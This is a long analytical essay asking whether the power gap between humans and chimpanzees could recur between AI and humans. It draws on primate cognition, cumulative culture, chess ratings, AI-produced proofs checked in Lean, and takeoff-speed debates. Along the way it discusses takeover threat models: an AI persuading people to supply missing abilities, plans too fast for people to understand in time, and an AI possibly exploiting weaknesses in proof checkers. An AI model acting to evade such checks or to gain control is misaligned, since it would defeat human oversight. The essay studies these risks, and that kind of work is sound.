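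Practice may also explain some of the chimpanzees' speed. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu and Cleo, both chimpanzees, responded to sets of four numerals in about 0.7 seconds, while untrained human adults took between 1 and 1.5 seconds.

Humans clearly outperform chimpanzees on tests of working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind while using them. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and put the chimpanzee's capacity at two items, give or take one, which they judged to be about the level of a four- or five-year-old child. Read had first inferred the chimpanzee figure from nut cracking, which requires an animal to coordinate a nut, a hammer stone and an anvil. The traditional human figure is seven, give or take two. The exact ratio is doubtful, because another common estimate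 for humans is only four, and a researcher on a separate study, writing in The Conversation, reports that the best chimpanzees remembered at least four items.

Holding more in mind should help a great deal with planning, following instructions and seeing how one step depends on another. It is therefore a plausible advantage of the individual human brain, and one that a test on toddlers would largely miss.

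There is evidence that chimpanzees can reason. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues hid food and gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about where it was. According to ScienceAlert, seeing a piece of apple go into a box counted as strong evidence, while hearing a rattle or seeing crumbs counted as weak. The chimpanzees changed their minds when the new evidence was stronger than the old and mostly kept to their first choice when it was weaker. The researchers concluded that the animals were weighing the evidence, an ability many people had regarded as a mark of human rationality.

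Research on ape minds also relies on few apes. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) provides the data behind 150 publications from a research centre in Leipzig, covering 2004 to 2021. The studies all drew on the same 81 animals, 78 of which took part in more than one. Researchers could therefore repeatedly mistake an effect of that group's upbringing for a trait of apes in general.

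### Knowledge that no one person invented

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture sets humans apart. Some of his evidence comes from capable adults who lacked the cultural knowledge they needed. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They knew that the local Yandruwandha people made flour from the spore cases of a fern called nardoo, so they ate it in large amounts. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers seem to have skipped the steps that made it safe. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had normal brains, and hunger gave them a strong reason to work out how to prepare nardoo safely.

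In Henrich's explanation, people closely copy those who are successful or respected, including steps whose purpose they don't understand. Now and then someone improves a technique, by luck or insight, and others copy that too. After enough generations, a group has techniques that none of its members could have designed. A large population with good links between groups will produce more improvements and lose fewer, so Henrich calls it a collective brain.

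The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo basin, use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual in the study knew all of them, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*. Gorillas use nine of those plants and chimpanzees six. Models and laboratory experiments suggest that knowledge builds up best when groups are in partial contact, because groups in complete contact all settle on the same solution and isolated groups have nobody to combine ideas with.

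The best argument for culture is that humans had large brains for a long time before they achieved much with them. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains of modern size. For roughly 96% of the time since then, until farming began about 12,000 years ago, people lived in small numbers by hunting and gathering, and had far less power over other species than we have today. They did have some, since they used fire and spears and had reached Australia by boat some 50,000 years ago.

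The brain continued to change after 300,000 years ago. The Moroccan skulls are longer and lower than ours, and the rounder modern shape appeared only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so some of the later inventions may be partly due to changes in the brain. Other researchers attribute the change in tools during that period to better links between populations, a proposal discussed in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*. The last 12,000 years are easier to interpret, because brains cannot have improved nearly enough in that time to account for the difference between a Neolithic village and a space programme.

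Culture explains most of the difference between us and our ancestors, but that doesn't mean it alone explains the difference between us and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years to develop, and they still use simple tools, such as sticks to fish for termites.

### Chimpanzees have some culture too

Chimpanzee groups differ in which tools they use and how. Until recently, many researchers thought that these traditions did not accumulate, and some doubted that chimpanzees copy techniques from one another at all. On the sceptical view, an ape may learn from others where food is or which objects are worth handling, but it works out the method for itself, so a technique that no ape can invent alone could never spread. Supporters of this view point to captive apes who started cracking nuts without a demonstration. But a community of wild chimpanzees had access to nuts and stones for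 more than a year, and none of them learned to crack the nuts.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put the sceptical view to a direct test. They gave two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that worked like a vending machine. To get peanuts, an animal had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. The animals wanted the peanuts badly enough to break the lid off in the first week. Yet in three months, with about 75 balls lying around, none of them worked out how to use the drawer.

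The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the trick, all after watching at least nine successful attempts. The order in which they learned matched the record of who had watched whom, and a model in which everyone learned alone received 0.6% of the statistical support. Thieves took many of the recordings from the three-month phase, but the conclusion doesn't depend on counting failed attempts.

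Chimpanzees can therefore learn from each other a skill they failed to invent, which is one requirement of cumulative culture. But they aren't very good at it. A female called Maggie saw 289 successful demonstrations and never got a peanut using the drawer. The experiment also did not test whether chimpanzees would improve on what they had copied.

*Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) examines whether chimpanzees improve their tools by building on earlier ones. Female chimpanzees move between groups, so genetic data can show which populations were once in contact. Some sites have complex toolsets, and others have simpler versions with mostly the same parts. According to UZH News, genetic markers link these sites through past migrations, which suggests that chimpanzees made the complex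 versions by adding to the simple ones. The evidence is indirect, since nobody watched this happen. The researchers found only a few instances, which they attribute to weak links between groups. Migliano, one of the researchers, describes chimpanzee cumulative culture as "at an early stage of development".

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compare human culture with animal traditions and some forms of biological inheritance, and conclude that cumulative culture as such cannot be what separates us from chimpanzees. Other species also copy faithfully and accumulate changes gradually. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Homing pigeons have improved their routes over several "generations" of flights in which experienced birds flew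 with newcomers.

Morgan and Feldman consider seven other explanations and settle on scope as what separates human culture from animal culture. Animal traditions concern a few activities, mainly feeding and courtship, and a whale song can grow more elaborate for centuries but remains a whale song. Human culture has no such limit, since people accumulate knowledge about soil, debt, vaccines and knitting, and regularly invent new subjects.

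This amends Henrich's account more than it contradicts it, because an open-ended culture still has to accumulate to produce a spacecraft. It also changes the kind of gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees would have some cumulative culture and humans much more, which is a difference of degree, but only humans would have open-endedness. The writer Magnus Vinding thinks that such a zero-to-one leap, from lacking an ability altogether to having it, cannot be repeated.

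### Human culture with an ape's brain

The most direct way to separate the effects of brain and culture is to bring up an ape among people. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much like a child. After years of training she could say about four words, with difficulty. Speech was an unfair test, because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. Kanzi, a bonobo, used a keyboard of symbols instead. He learned an extraordinary amount for an ape, but a human child with the same teachers would have gone on to ask questions, tell stories and eventually teach someone else.

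| | With human culture | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human brain** | Farms, cities and spacecraft | Probably few distinctively human skills |
| **Ape brain** | Kanzi's 200 or so symbols | Termite fishing and nut cracking |

The entry in the top right-hand corner of the table is a prediction, because nobody can ethically run that experiment. The entry below Kanzi's heading counts against the idea that culture explains everything, since he was surrounded by human culture but could take up only a little of it. Working memory is an obvious candidate for what limited him. An animal that can hold two or three things in mind might manage a nut, a hammer and an anvil but not a recipe with twenty steps. Language is another candidate. The evidence does not settle how much each contributes, or whether having more neurons was enough to produce human working memory and language.

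Human power can't meaningfully be divided into a percentage from brains and a percentage from culture, because the value of each depends on the other. Brains and culture also shaped each other over time. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and Herculano-Houzel has argued that our ancestors could support one only once they learned to cook, which gets more energy out of the same food. Cooking is a skill that people learn from others. Henrich similarly argues that once survival depended on learned skills, natural selection favoured brains that were better at learning them.

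Most of the visible difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from culture, which only certain kinds of brain can sustain. The premise that humans control apes "because they are more intelligent" is true only if intelligence includes the ability to learn from others about an open-ended range of subjects, and it leaves out the thousands of years over which that learning accumulated. In Bostrom's short 2009 piece, human brains led to power through social organisation and accumulated technology. This account fits the primate evidence better than Russell's.

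## Whether the gap can repeat between AI and humans

Humans gained power over chimpanzees because they could learn from one another about an open-ended range of subjects and kept adding to that knowledge for thousands of years. The fourth check is whether the same mechanism can operate between AI and humans. It cannot work in quite the same way, because humans already have language, science and technology. To put humans where chimpanzees are now, an AI would need either an ability that humans lack or so much more of the abilities they have that the outcome is the same.

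### Leaps that happen only once

Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap between chimpanzees and humans cannot repeat between humans and AI, because the important differences were zero-to-one, meaning that humans have something chimpanzees lack entirely. One of these differences is symbolic language, which lets people develop concepts and theories. Chimpanzees have no physics at all, while human physicists predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence could improve those predictions slightly, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to physics or discover natural selection a second time.

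The other difference was cumulative technology. Our ancestors once got energy only by digesting food, while humanity now harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. We also store knowledge in books and on hard disks, rather than only in our heads as they did. AI may add to these gains, but humanity already adds to them every year, so Vinding counts further gains as differences of degree.

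He writes that only humans improve on their ancestors' inventions, but research on chimpanzee toolsets counts against this. Research on working memory also counts against his claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than we do. His argument still holds if what went from zero to one was open-ended accumulation, rather than accumulation of any kind.

The timing is a bigger problem for him. Vinding stresses that most of the leap came long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and that it unfolded gradually through culture. Early humans could presumably have learned physics if anyone had been there to teach them. But people 50,000 years ago almost certainly had language and were improving their tools, so by his definition they were already above zero. Nearly all the power that separates them from a modern state came later, through further gains of the same kind. A leap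 that takes tens of thousands of years is hard to distinguish from a very large difference of degree, and a difference of that kind can occur again between AI and humans.

Gaps between human groups can also decide who holds power. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed about 12,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost around 50 of its own. Both sides had language, writing and firearms. Vinding could answer that the Sudanese were able to learn how a machine gun works, which no chimpanzee ever will. That difference matters in any conflict that lasts for a generation, but it did not help the Sudanese soldiers during the battle.

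Vinding also has to assume that no further zero-to-one abilities exist. A chimpanzee could not have listed algebra among the abilities it lacked, and we may be equally unable to name the ones we lack. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says that we don't know where the next threshold is, and the post's author thinks it an open question whether there is one. This argument leaves the possibility open but doesn't make it likely, since anyone can posit an ability that nobody can describe.

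One candidate, however, is copying. No hospital can copy its best surgeon, but anyone with the right files and enough hardware can copy a trained AI. This is a zero-to-one difference in Vinding's sense. Whether it could matter as much as language did depends on how copying affects the accumulation of knowledge.

### What chess shows about headroom

In Yudkowsky's diagram, the village idiot and Einstein are side by side, with a vast empty stretch to their right. Vinding tests this picture on chess, where the Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

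A beginner has a rating of about 300, and an expert has 2000 to 2199. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating any human has achieved. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600, so he puts the distance from Carlsen to perfection at around 700 points. The weaker side's expected score is then 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or 1 divided by 57.2, which is about 1.7%. The unrounded ratings give these results:

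| Match | Gap in points | Weaker player's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner (300) against Carlsen (2882) | 2582 | About 1 in 2.9 million |
| Expert (2100) against Carlsen (2882) | 782 | 1.1% |
| Carlsen (2882) against a perfect player (3600) | 718 | 1.6% |

By this measure, the human range is more than three times as long as the stretch above it, the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture.

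Since Vinding wrote, Stockfish, the leading free engine, has reached ratings above 3600 on lists that hobbyists compile from games between engines. Either the ceiling is higher than the estimates suggested, or ratings on those lists do not match human ones. The two scales have diverged because engines seldom play rated games against people. Nobody can therefore say exactly how many points separate Carlsen from Stockfish, though Stockfish would certainly win a match.

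The beginner and Carlsen differ mainly in training, since Carlsen was once a beginner with much the same brain. Yudkowsky's line represents distance in brain design, so a wide range of chess ratings does not refute it. But the ratings do show that two people with very similar brain designs can perform at vastly different levels. Anyone who uses the diagram to predict AI's abilities has to allow for that.

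The rules of chess put a ceiling on how well anyone can do. With perfect play on both sides the game is probably a draw, so even a far more intelligent player can't score more than half a point against an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. The ceiling is much lower in noughts and crosses, where most ten-year-olds reach it, and very high in multiplying large numbers, where computers far surpassed humans decades ago. We therefore can't infer much from chess about how far AI could surpass humans at designing drugs or running a company.

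Chess is more informative about how a modest lead can be enough to win nearly every time. The rating gap above Carlsen looks small, yet it would leave him, the best human player in history, with fewer than two points from a hundred games. But chess gives both players the same pieces, and a player who starts a queen ahead can beat a much better one. Humans would also start a conflict with AI ahead, because they would control the power stations, the factories and the armies.

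Human mathematical ability was evidently not the highest possible. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n^3 operations, and since the late 1960s researchers had looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. Many were confident that it was 2. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that it is exactly 9/4. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he was most shocked by the proof that the exponent is greater than 2. He had never expected proving that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in his field.

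The same theorem establishes a ceiling. However intelligent a future machine may be, it will not find a method with a lower exponent.

### Doing without a single scale

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both place minds on a single line from less to more intelligent. Kelly argued against such lines in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has evidence for any correct way to rank them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in most other ways we care about. Kelly compares minds to pieces of music, which differ in pitch and tempo as well as volume.

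He also suggests that humans may be at or near the limit of intelligence. Physical quantities such as speed are finite, so intelligence probably is too, and he sees no evidence that its limit is far above us. But a finite limit can still be far above us. The speed of light, for example, is more than 20 million times that of the fastest sprinter.

Kelly's argument from trade-offs now looks weak. He held that a mind built to do everything cannot match specialised ones, just as a Swiss army knife does nothing very well. This still holds in chess, where a dedicated engine beats a general-purpose model. But Claude, a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and draft letters, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance.

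In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Ranking two minds overall would require listing every type of task, weighting each one and combining the scores. Another list with other weights would be just as reasonable and could give a very different ranking. They add that nobody can plot an "intelligence explosion" without a single quantity for the vertical axis.

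Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence may be superhuman at one task and make mistakes at another that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such an error does not show that a system is generally weak, any more than an optical illusion shows that people are. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system can do much else. They think AI will probably continue to do worse than humans at some things even when it is extremely good at many others.

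If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, headroom has to be judged separately for each kind of work, and it ranges from none in noughts and crosses to a great deal elsewhere. This weakens the control argument less, because control depends on the abilities that decide a particular contest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say no theorist can supply weights for different abilities, but the contest determines how much each one matters. Chimpanzees, for example, climb better than we do, but that doesn't help them against people with chainsaws.

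Unevenness affects control differently, because ruling a society takes many abilities at once, including planning, persuasion, physical work and keeping the electricity on. A system that is superhuman at mathematics but cannot maintain a power station might do terrible damage, yet it would still need us. Anyone judging the control argument should therefore look more at the weakest ability that control requires than at the average. Even then, a missing ability gives limited protection, because an AI could pay or persuade people to supply it, much as hunters use a dog's sense of smell.

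Progress also requires more than intelligence of any kind. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of brainpower is all that holds progress back. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. Biologists have to do experiments and wait for the cells to age. Burke and Wills could not have learned to prepare nardoo by thinking harder either.

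### Who inherits human culture

If human power comes mostly from culture, the comparison with AI looks weaker at first. Large brains did little for early humans until culture had built up, so a better artificial brain might not achieve much by itself either. Vinding makes this point against people who expect that improving one machine's "brain" would transform the world. The machine would also face several billion people with libraries, laboratories and governments, a much more formidable rival than a lone human.

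But unlike early humans, AI does not have to wait for culture to accumulate. Language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they start with the results of thousands of years of other people's work. In line with the cultural explanation, one commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that a modern training program would have achieved very much in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from.

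AI systems also pass on knowledge more easily than people do. A second commenter notes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. The copy does not have to age, and it can be an expert in many fields at once. Among humans, years may pass before anyone notices that a result in one field solves a problem in another. AI systems can also share what they find. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a test had pooled information.

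Henrich argues that a collective brain improves as it gains more minds and better links between them. AI developers can add minds by buying hardware, and the links are already fast. The cultural explanation therefore makes it more plausible in one respect that AI could take control, because it replaces a vague claim about superior brains with a process that machines might carry out faster than people do. On this explanation, a single brilliant system would be less worrying than a large population of fairly capable ones that build on each other's work without much human help.

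A million copies of one model have less variety than a million people because they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Collective knowledge depends partly on differences between groups, so adding more copies does not bring in new ideas as a foreign visitor might. If one copy works something out during a task, the others benefit only if it leaves a record they can find or the developer uses the discovery in later training.

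Much human skill has also never been written down. A model can be trained on everything published about nardoo and still lack a step that the Yandruwandha taught by showing. Video and robots may fill some of these gaps, but slowly, because someone has to demonstrate each skill in front of a camera or sensor.

Humans are also better placed than chimpanzees because they can read what AI systems write, whereas chimpanzees have gained nothing from human libraries. If AI systems add to human culture instead of starting a separate one, humans get some of the benefit, including the ability to use it to defend themselves. How much they benefit depends on how much they can understand.

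### Proofs as a test of incomprehension

Hanson (1998) argued against the idea that superintelligence would be incomprehensible long before his debate with Yudkowsky. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to a mailing list, he wrote that computer science, psychology and philosophy already provide concepts for describing a "zoo of possible minds". He admitted that people could not predict every detail of how such minds would interact, but he doubted that all the important concepts were out of reach. He thought humans could understand "just about anything important" given enough people and time.

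Vinding quotes a similar passage in which Hanson considers the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson answers that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly. Humans can, so our position would be different. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines our descendants turning the whole solar system into an enormous computer and can still say a good deal about it. Physics limits how much it could compute, the speed of light would delay its messages to other stars, and game theory suggests that programs inside it would compete for resources.

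Naam cannot say what the computer would be thinking about. People can know the limits on a mind without being able to follow its plans, just as a chess player can know all the rules, and know that the engine will win, without seeing why it has just moved its rook.

Hanson's "enough time" is also a demanding condition. Kelly, arguing about whether silicon can reproduce human thought, points out that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time. The same condition applies to people working with pencil and paper, and someone who needs a thousand years to follow a plan cannot veto it.

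The AI mathematics of autumn 2026 provides some evidence, because machines solved problems that people had failed to solve, and people then tried to understand the solutions. Experts succeeded in understanding the solution to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed that if the output of a low-degree polynomial varies substantially, at least one of its inputs must have a noticeable influence on it. This matters to quantum computing because a polynomial can describe a quantum computer's answer to a yes-or-no question about a string of bits. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, then the next, and stop when the rest hardly affect the answer. So for most random inputs, the quantum computer has no exponential advantage in the number of bits it must look up.

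The proof came from the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) and an unreleased Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Two days after the announcement, Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that human experts had gone over the proof and understood it, though he had not yet understood it himself. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition. Aaronson thinks humans would very likely have proved the conjecture with some more years. This resembles the milder possibility Conitzer considered, in which AI does what talented people could have done with enough time.

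On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to certain problems. A day later, almost no human had understood almost any of the results, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described part of the proof as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

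Some of her complaints were about bad writing, such as scattered claims and citations of irrelevant work. When she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, for a sensible statement of what one component did, it put one together from passages all over the paper. She also expected mathematicians to learn a lot from the proof. Her position was therefore unlike that of a chimpanzee watching a parliament, which understands far too little to criticise the details.

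The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much longer. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any given point stays very close to what a simple random model predicts. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of computer code, without a paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). One person reading fifty pages a day would need almost fourteen years to finish.

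Yet mathematicians knew within about a day that the proof was correct. Alpöge's code was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describe how they confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles, which dozens of people tested.
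3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid according to several checking programs, some of them by outside developers working in different programming languages.

To do any of this, people had to understand the statement and have good reason to trust the checkers, but they didn't have to follow the argument. Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the system's remaining weaknesses, though he saw no sign that this had happened here.

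Understanding the argument will take longer, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and reconstruct them. But according to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, humans already know much of the material, and a large part of the difficulty is the argument's length.

These cases count against the claim that AI's work must be as incomprehensible to us as politics is to chimpanzees. They can't rule out that a superintelligence might have ideas no human could learn. So far, people have been able to check the most important results and have begun to understand some of them. The obstacles people describe are length, speed and poor presentation, and AI can help with the presentation.

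The incomprehension argument could still succeed in practice if an AI's plans are too long, and carried out too quickly, for people to understand them in time. If people need five years to understand a plan that an AI can carry out in a week, they might as well be unable to understand it. Mathematicians can safely fall behind because an unread theorem does no harm, but a government that lets AI run its power grid or its army has less time to catch up.

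Most plans also have nothing like Lean to check them. Experts had agreed on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis before AI proved it, but nobody has an exact statement of what would make an economic policy good, and no program can certify that a policy is good. AI can help people check ordinary prose as well as code. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. But people who rely on an AI to explain another AI's plan have to trust the explanation, and if the explanation of a policy is false, they have no formal proof to fall back on.

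Even a perfect certificate only lets someone directing an AI accept or reject a finished plan. To change the plan without breaking it, they have to know what each part is for. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's related view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves.

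## What human evolution says about the speed of AI progress

The first animals with nervous systems lived roughly 600 million years ago. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, in the last 1% of that time. Since then, our lineage's brains have grown to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and we have built farms, cities and spacecraft. People who expect a fast takeoff infer that the returns to better minds rise steeply somewhere around the human level. If so, an AI that had improved slowly for decades might advance rapidly after one more modest change.

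The human leap was sudden only by the standards of natural selection, and it is unclear how to convert evolutionary time into engineering time. Nothing ties a year of engineering to any particular number of years of evolution, so 1% of the roughly 70 years people have worked on AI, or eight months, is not a reliable estimate of how long a similar leap in AI would take.

We can compare the effects of size more directly, because developers regularly enlarge their models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2 from the year before, which amounts to more than four triplings. GPT-3 was a much better writer, but the difference was far smaller than that between an ape and an engineer. By August 2025 companies had carried out several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline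 updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw no very large jumps in that year's progress. A parameter is not a neuron, so these cases don't refute the inference, but they do suggest that tripling the size of a mind has no fixed effect, and that we need to know why the effect was so large in our ancestors.

### What natural selection rewarded

*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), gives an influential explanation. Chimpanzees do not live by designing technology or building up knowledge, so natural selection did little to improve those abilities in them. A simple change might have made chimpanzees far better at both and still not spread. Once these skills began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, selection could quickly make the easy improvements. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even when their group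 gains enormously.

AI developers want useful machines from the start. If a simple change would make AI much more useful, someone will probably find it while AI is still weak in other respects, so easy improvements don't accumulate undiscovered. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, even if other features of the technology change abruptly.

Even the smooth, slow takeoff Christiano describes would be fast. In it, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, whereas at 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

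In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo splits the argument into two claims and gives very rough odds for each. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to AI.

On the first claim, Ngo suggests that culture may have been of little use to apes until their other abilities improved. He draws on Lewis and Laland's work on copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes on average at the 10th learner, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At 95% it comes at the 20th, and at 99% at the 100th. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make a technique last much longer. If this is what happened, the steep rise came from culture itself, and AI might go through something similar. Ngo assigns a 40%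 probability to this kind of explanation, 45% to Christiano's, and 15% to the possibility that advanced cultural skills are too complex for an ape to acquire.

On the second claim, he points out that researchers overlook simple ideas too. For example, AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Developers may also be unable to train for exactly what they want. If they instead train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over, some important abilities would be side effects, as technology was in human evolution.

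This last worry has turned out to be reasonable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Developers do pursue usefulness, but they can train most directly for the parts they can score.

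In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should expect AI to follow the path from apes to humans exactly. But he pointed out that brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of designing a nuclear power station. He concluded that a small addition to a mind can make it capable in many subjects at once, whatever process produces the addition. The human case is good evidence that such additions exist, but much weaker evidence that AI will acquire one late and suddenly, because language models could already write passably about most subjects while they were still bad at reasoning.

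Ngo himself points out, in Christiano's favor, that people can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so even an AI with uneven abilities is worth paying for, whereas an animal in the wild has to manage everything itself. This makes a long period of partly useful AI more likely, and there has now been one. Christiano's explanation does not rule out a leap, but it accounts for the human one without assuming that intelligence always brings steeply rising returns.

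### A yard full of rocket cars

A second argument for fast progress, the one behind Bostrom's train analogy, is that the least and most intelligent humans have nearly identical brains, so an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range should pass the top almost at once.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars. They look much the same, but some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. The owner is building her own car, which is not yet as fast as the slowest one in the yard. Since the cars are so alike, she expects that once hers reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be very fast.

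She is wrong, because the slow cars are fast cars with something broken. A rocket car with a damaged fuel tank already has nearly all the design a fast car needs, so an afternoon of tinkering may fix it. But getting from the first car that can do two miles an hour to a working rocket car might take two centuries.

Harmful mutations may explain much of the variation in ability among people. New ones keep appearing while natural selection removes old ones, so a population will always contain a range of ability, however hard it would be to design a better brain. If mutations do explain much of that range, its width is weak evidence about how hard it is to engineer improvements. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago without any sign that it was about to quickly surpass living people.

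One commenter asked whether computers might also quickly become better instances of a single design. Grace replied that the best current AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that it would be strange for a well-funded field to have a good design and only broken copies of it. Something a little like that has happened, though. In 2022 Google DeepMind found that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. Its Chinchilla model outperformed an earlier model four times its size while using about as much computing power. Fixing such mistakes can produce quick gains, but Chinchilla's gain was much smaller than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein.

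The example of rocket cars does not apply to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which does seem to come from changes in design. Grace accepted in the comments that if selection for intelligence was weak, this gap should be fairly small too. But she doubted that one big insight would make AI cross it suddenly, because she knew of only about five cases, in any field, where progress had jumped ahead by the equivalent of 15 years or more.

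She also argued against a threshold idea like the one Ngo later proposed. If intelligence were useless below a certain level, she would expect animals to have either a lot of it or none, as with flight. Instead, their intelligence seems to vary along a spectrum. This is evidence against a threshold for intelligence in general, though there could still be one for culture.

### Learning that dies with each generation

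The third objection concerns the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods for controlling it stop working. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the leap in human abilities came from culture, through a mechanism that has no counterpart in AI training.

An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies. The next generation inherits only a slight change in the mix of genes. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two small adjustments a second over a generation of 20 years, or about 1.2 billion adjustments for each step of natural selection. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, the equivalent of about 120,000 adjustments is passed on each generation. On this estimate, culture advances roughly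 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

What earlier animals learned was lost when they died, so our ancestors gained an enormous new source of knowledge once they could pass on what they learned. AI developers have no similar untapped source, because they already use most of their computing power to train large models directly, and those models learn from text that contains the knowledge of earlier generations.

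Developers also usually train each new model from scratch, but this wastes little because every leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, perfect reuse of all earlier training would add only about 11% to the newest model's training (a tenth, plus a hundredth, plus a thousandth and so on).

The strictest form of the fourth check is Pope's conclusion that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and AI development lacks it, we should not use evolution at all to forecast AI.

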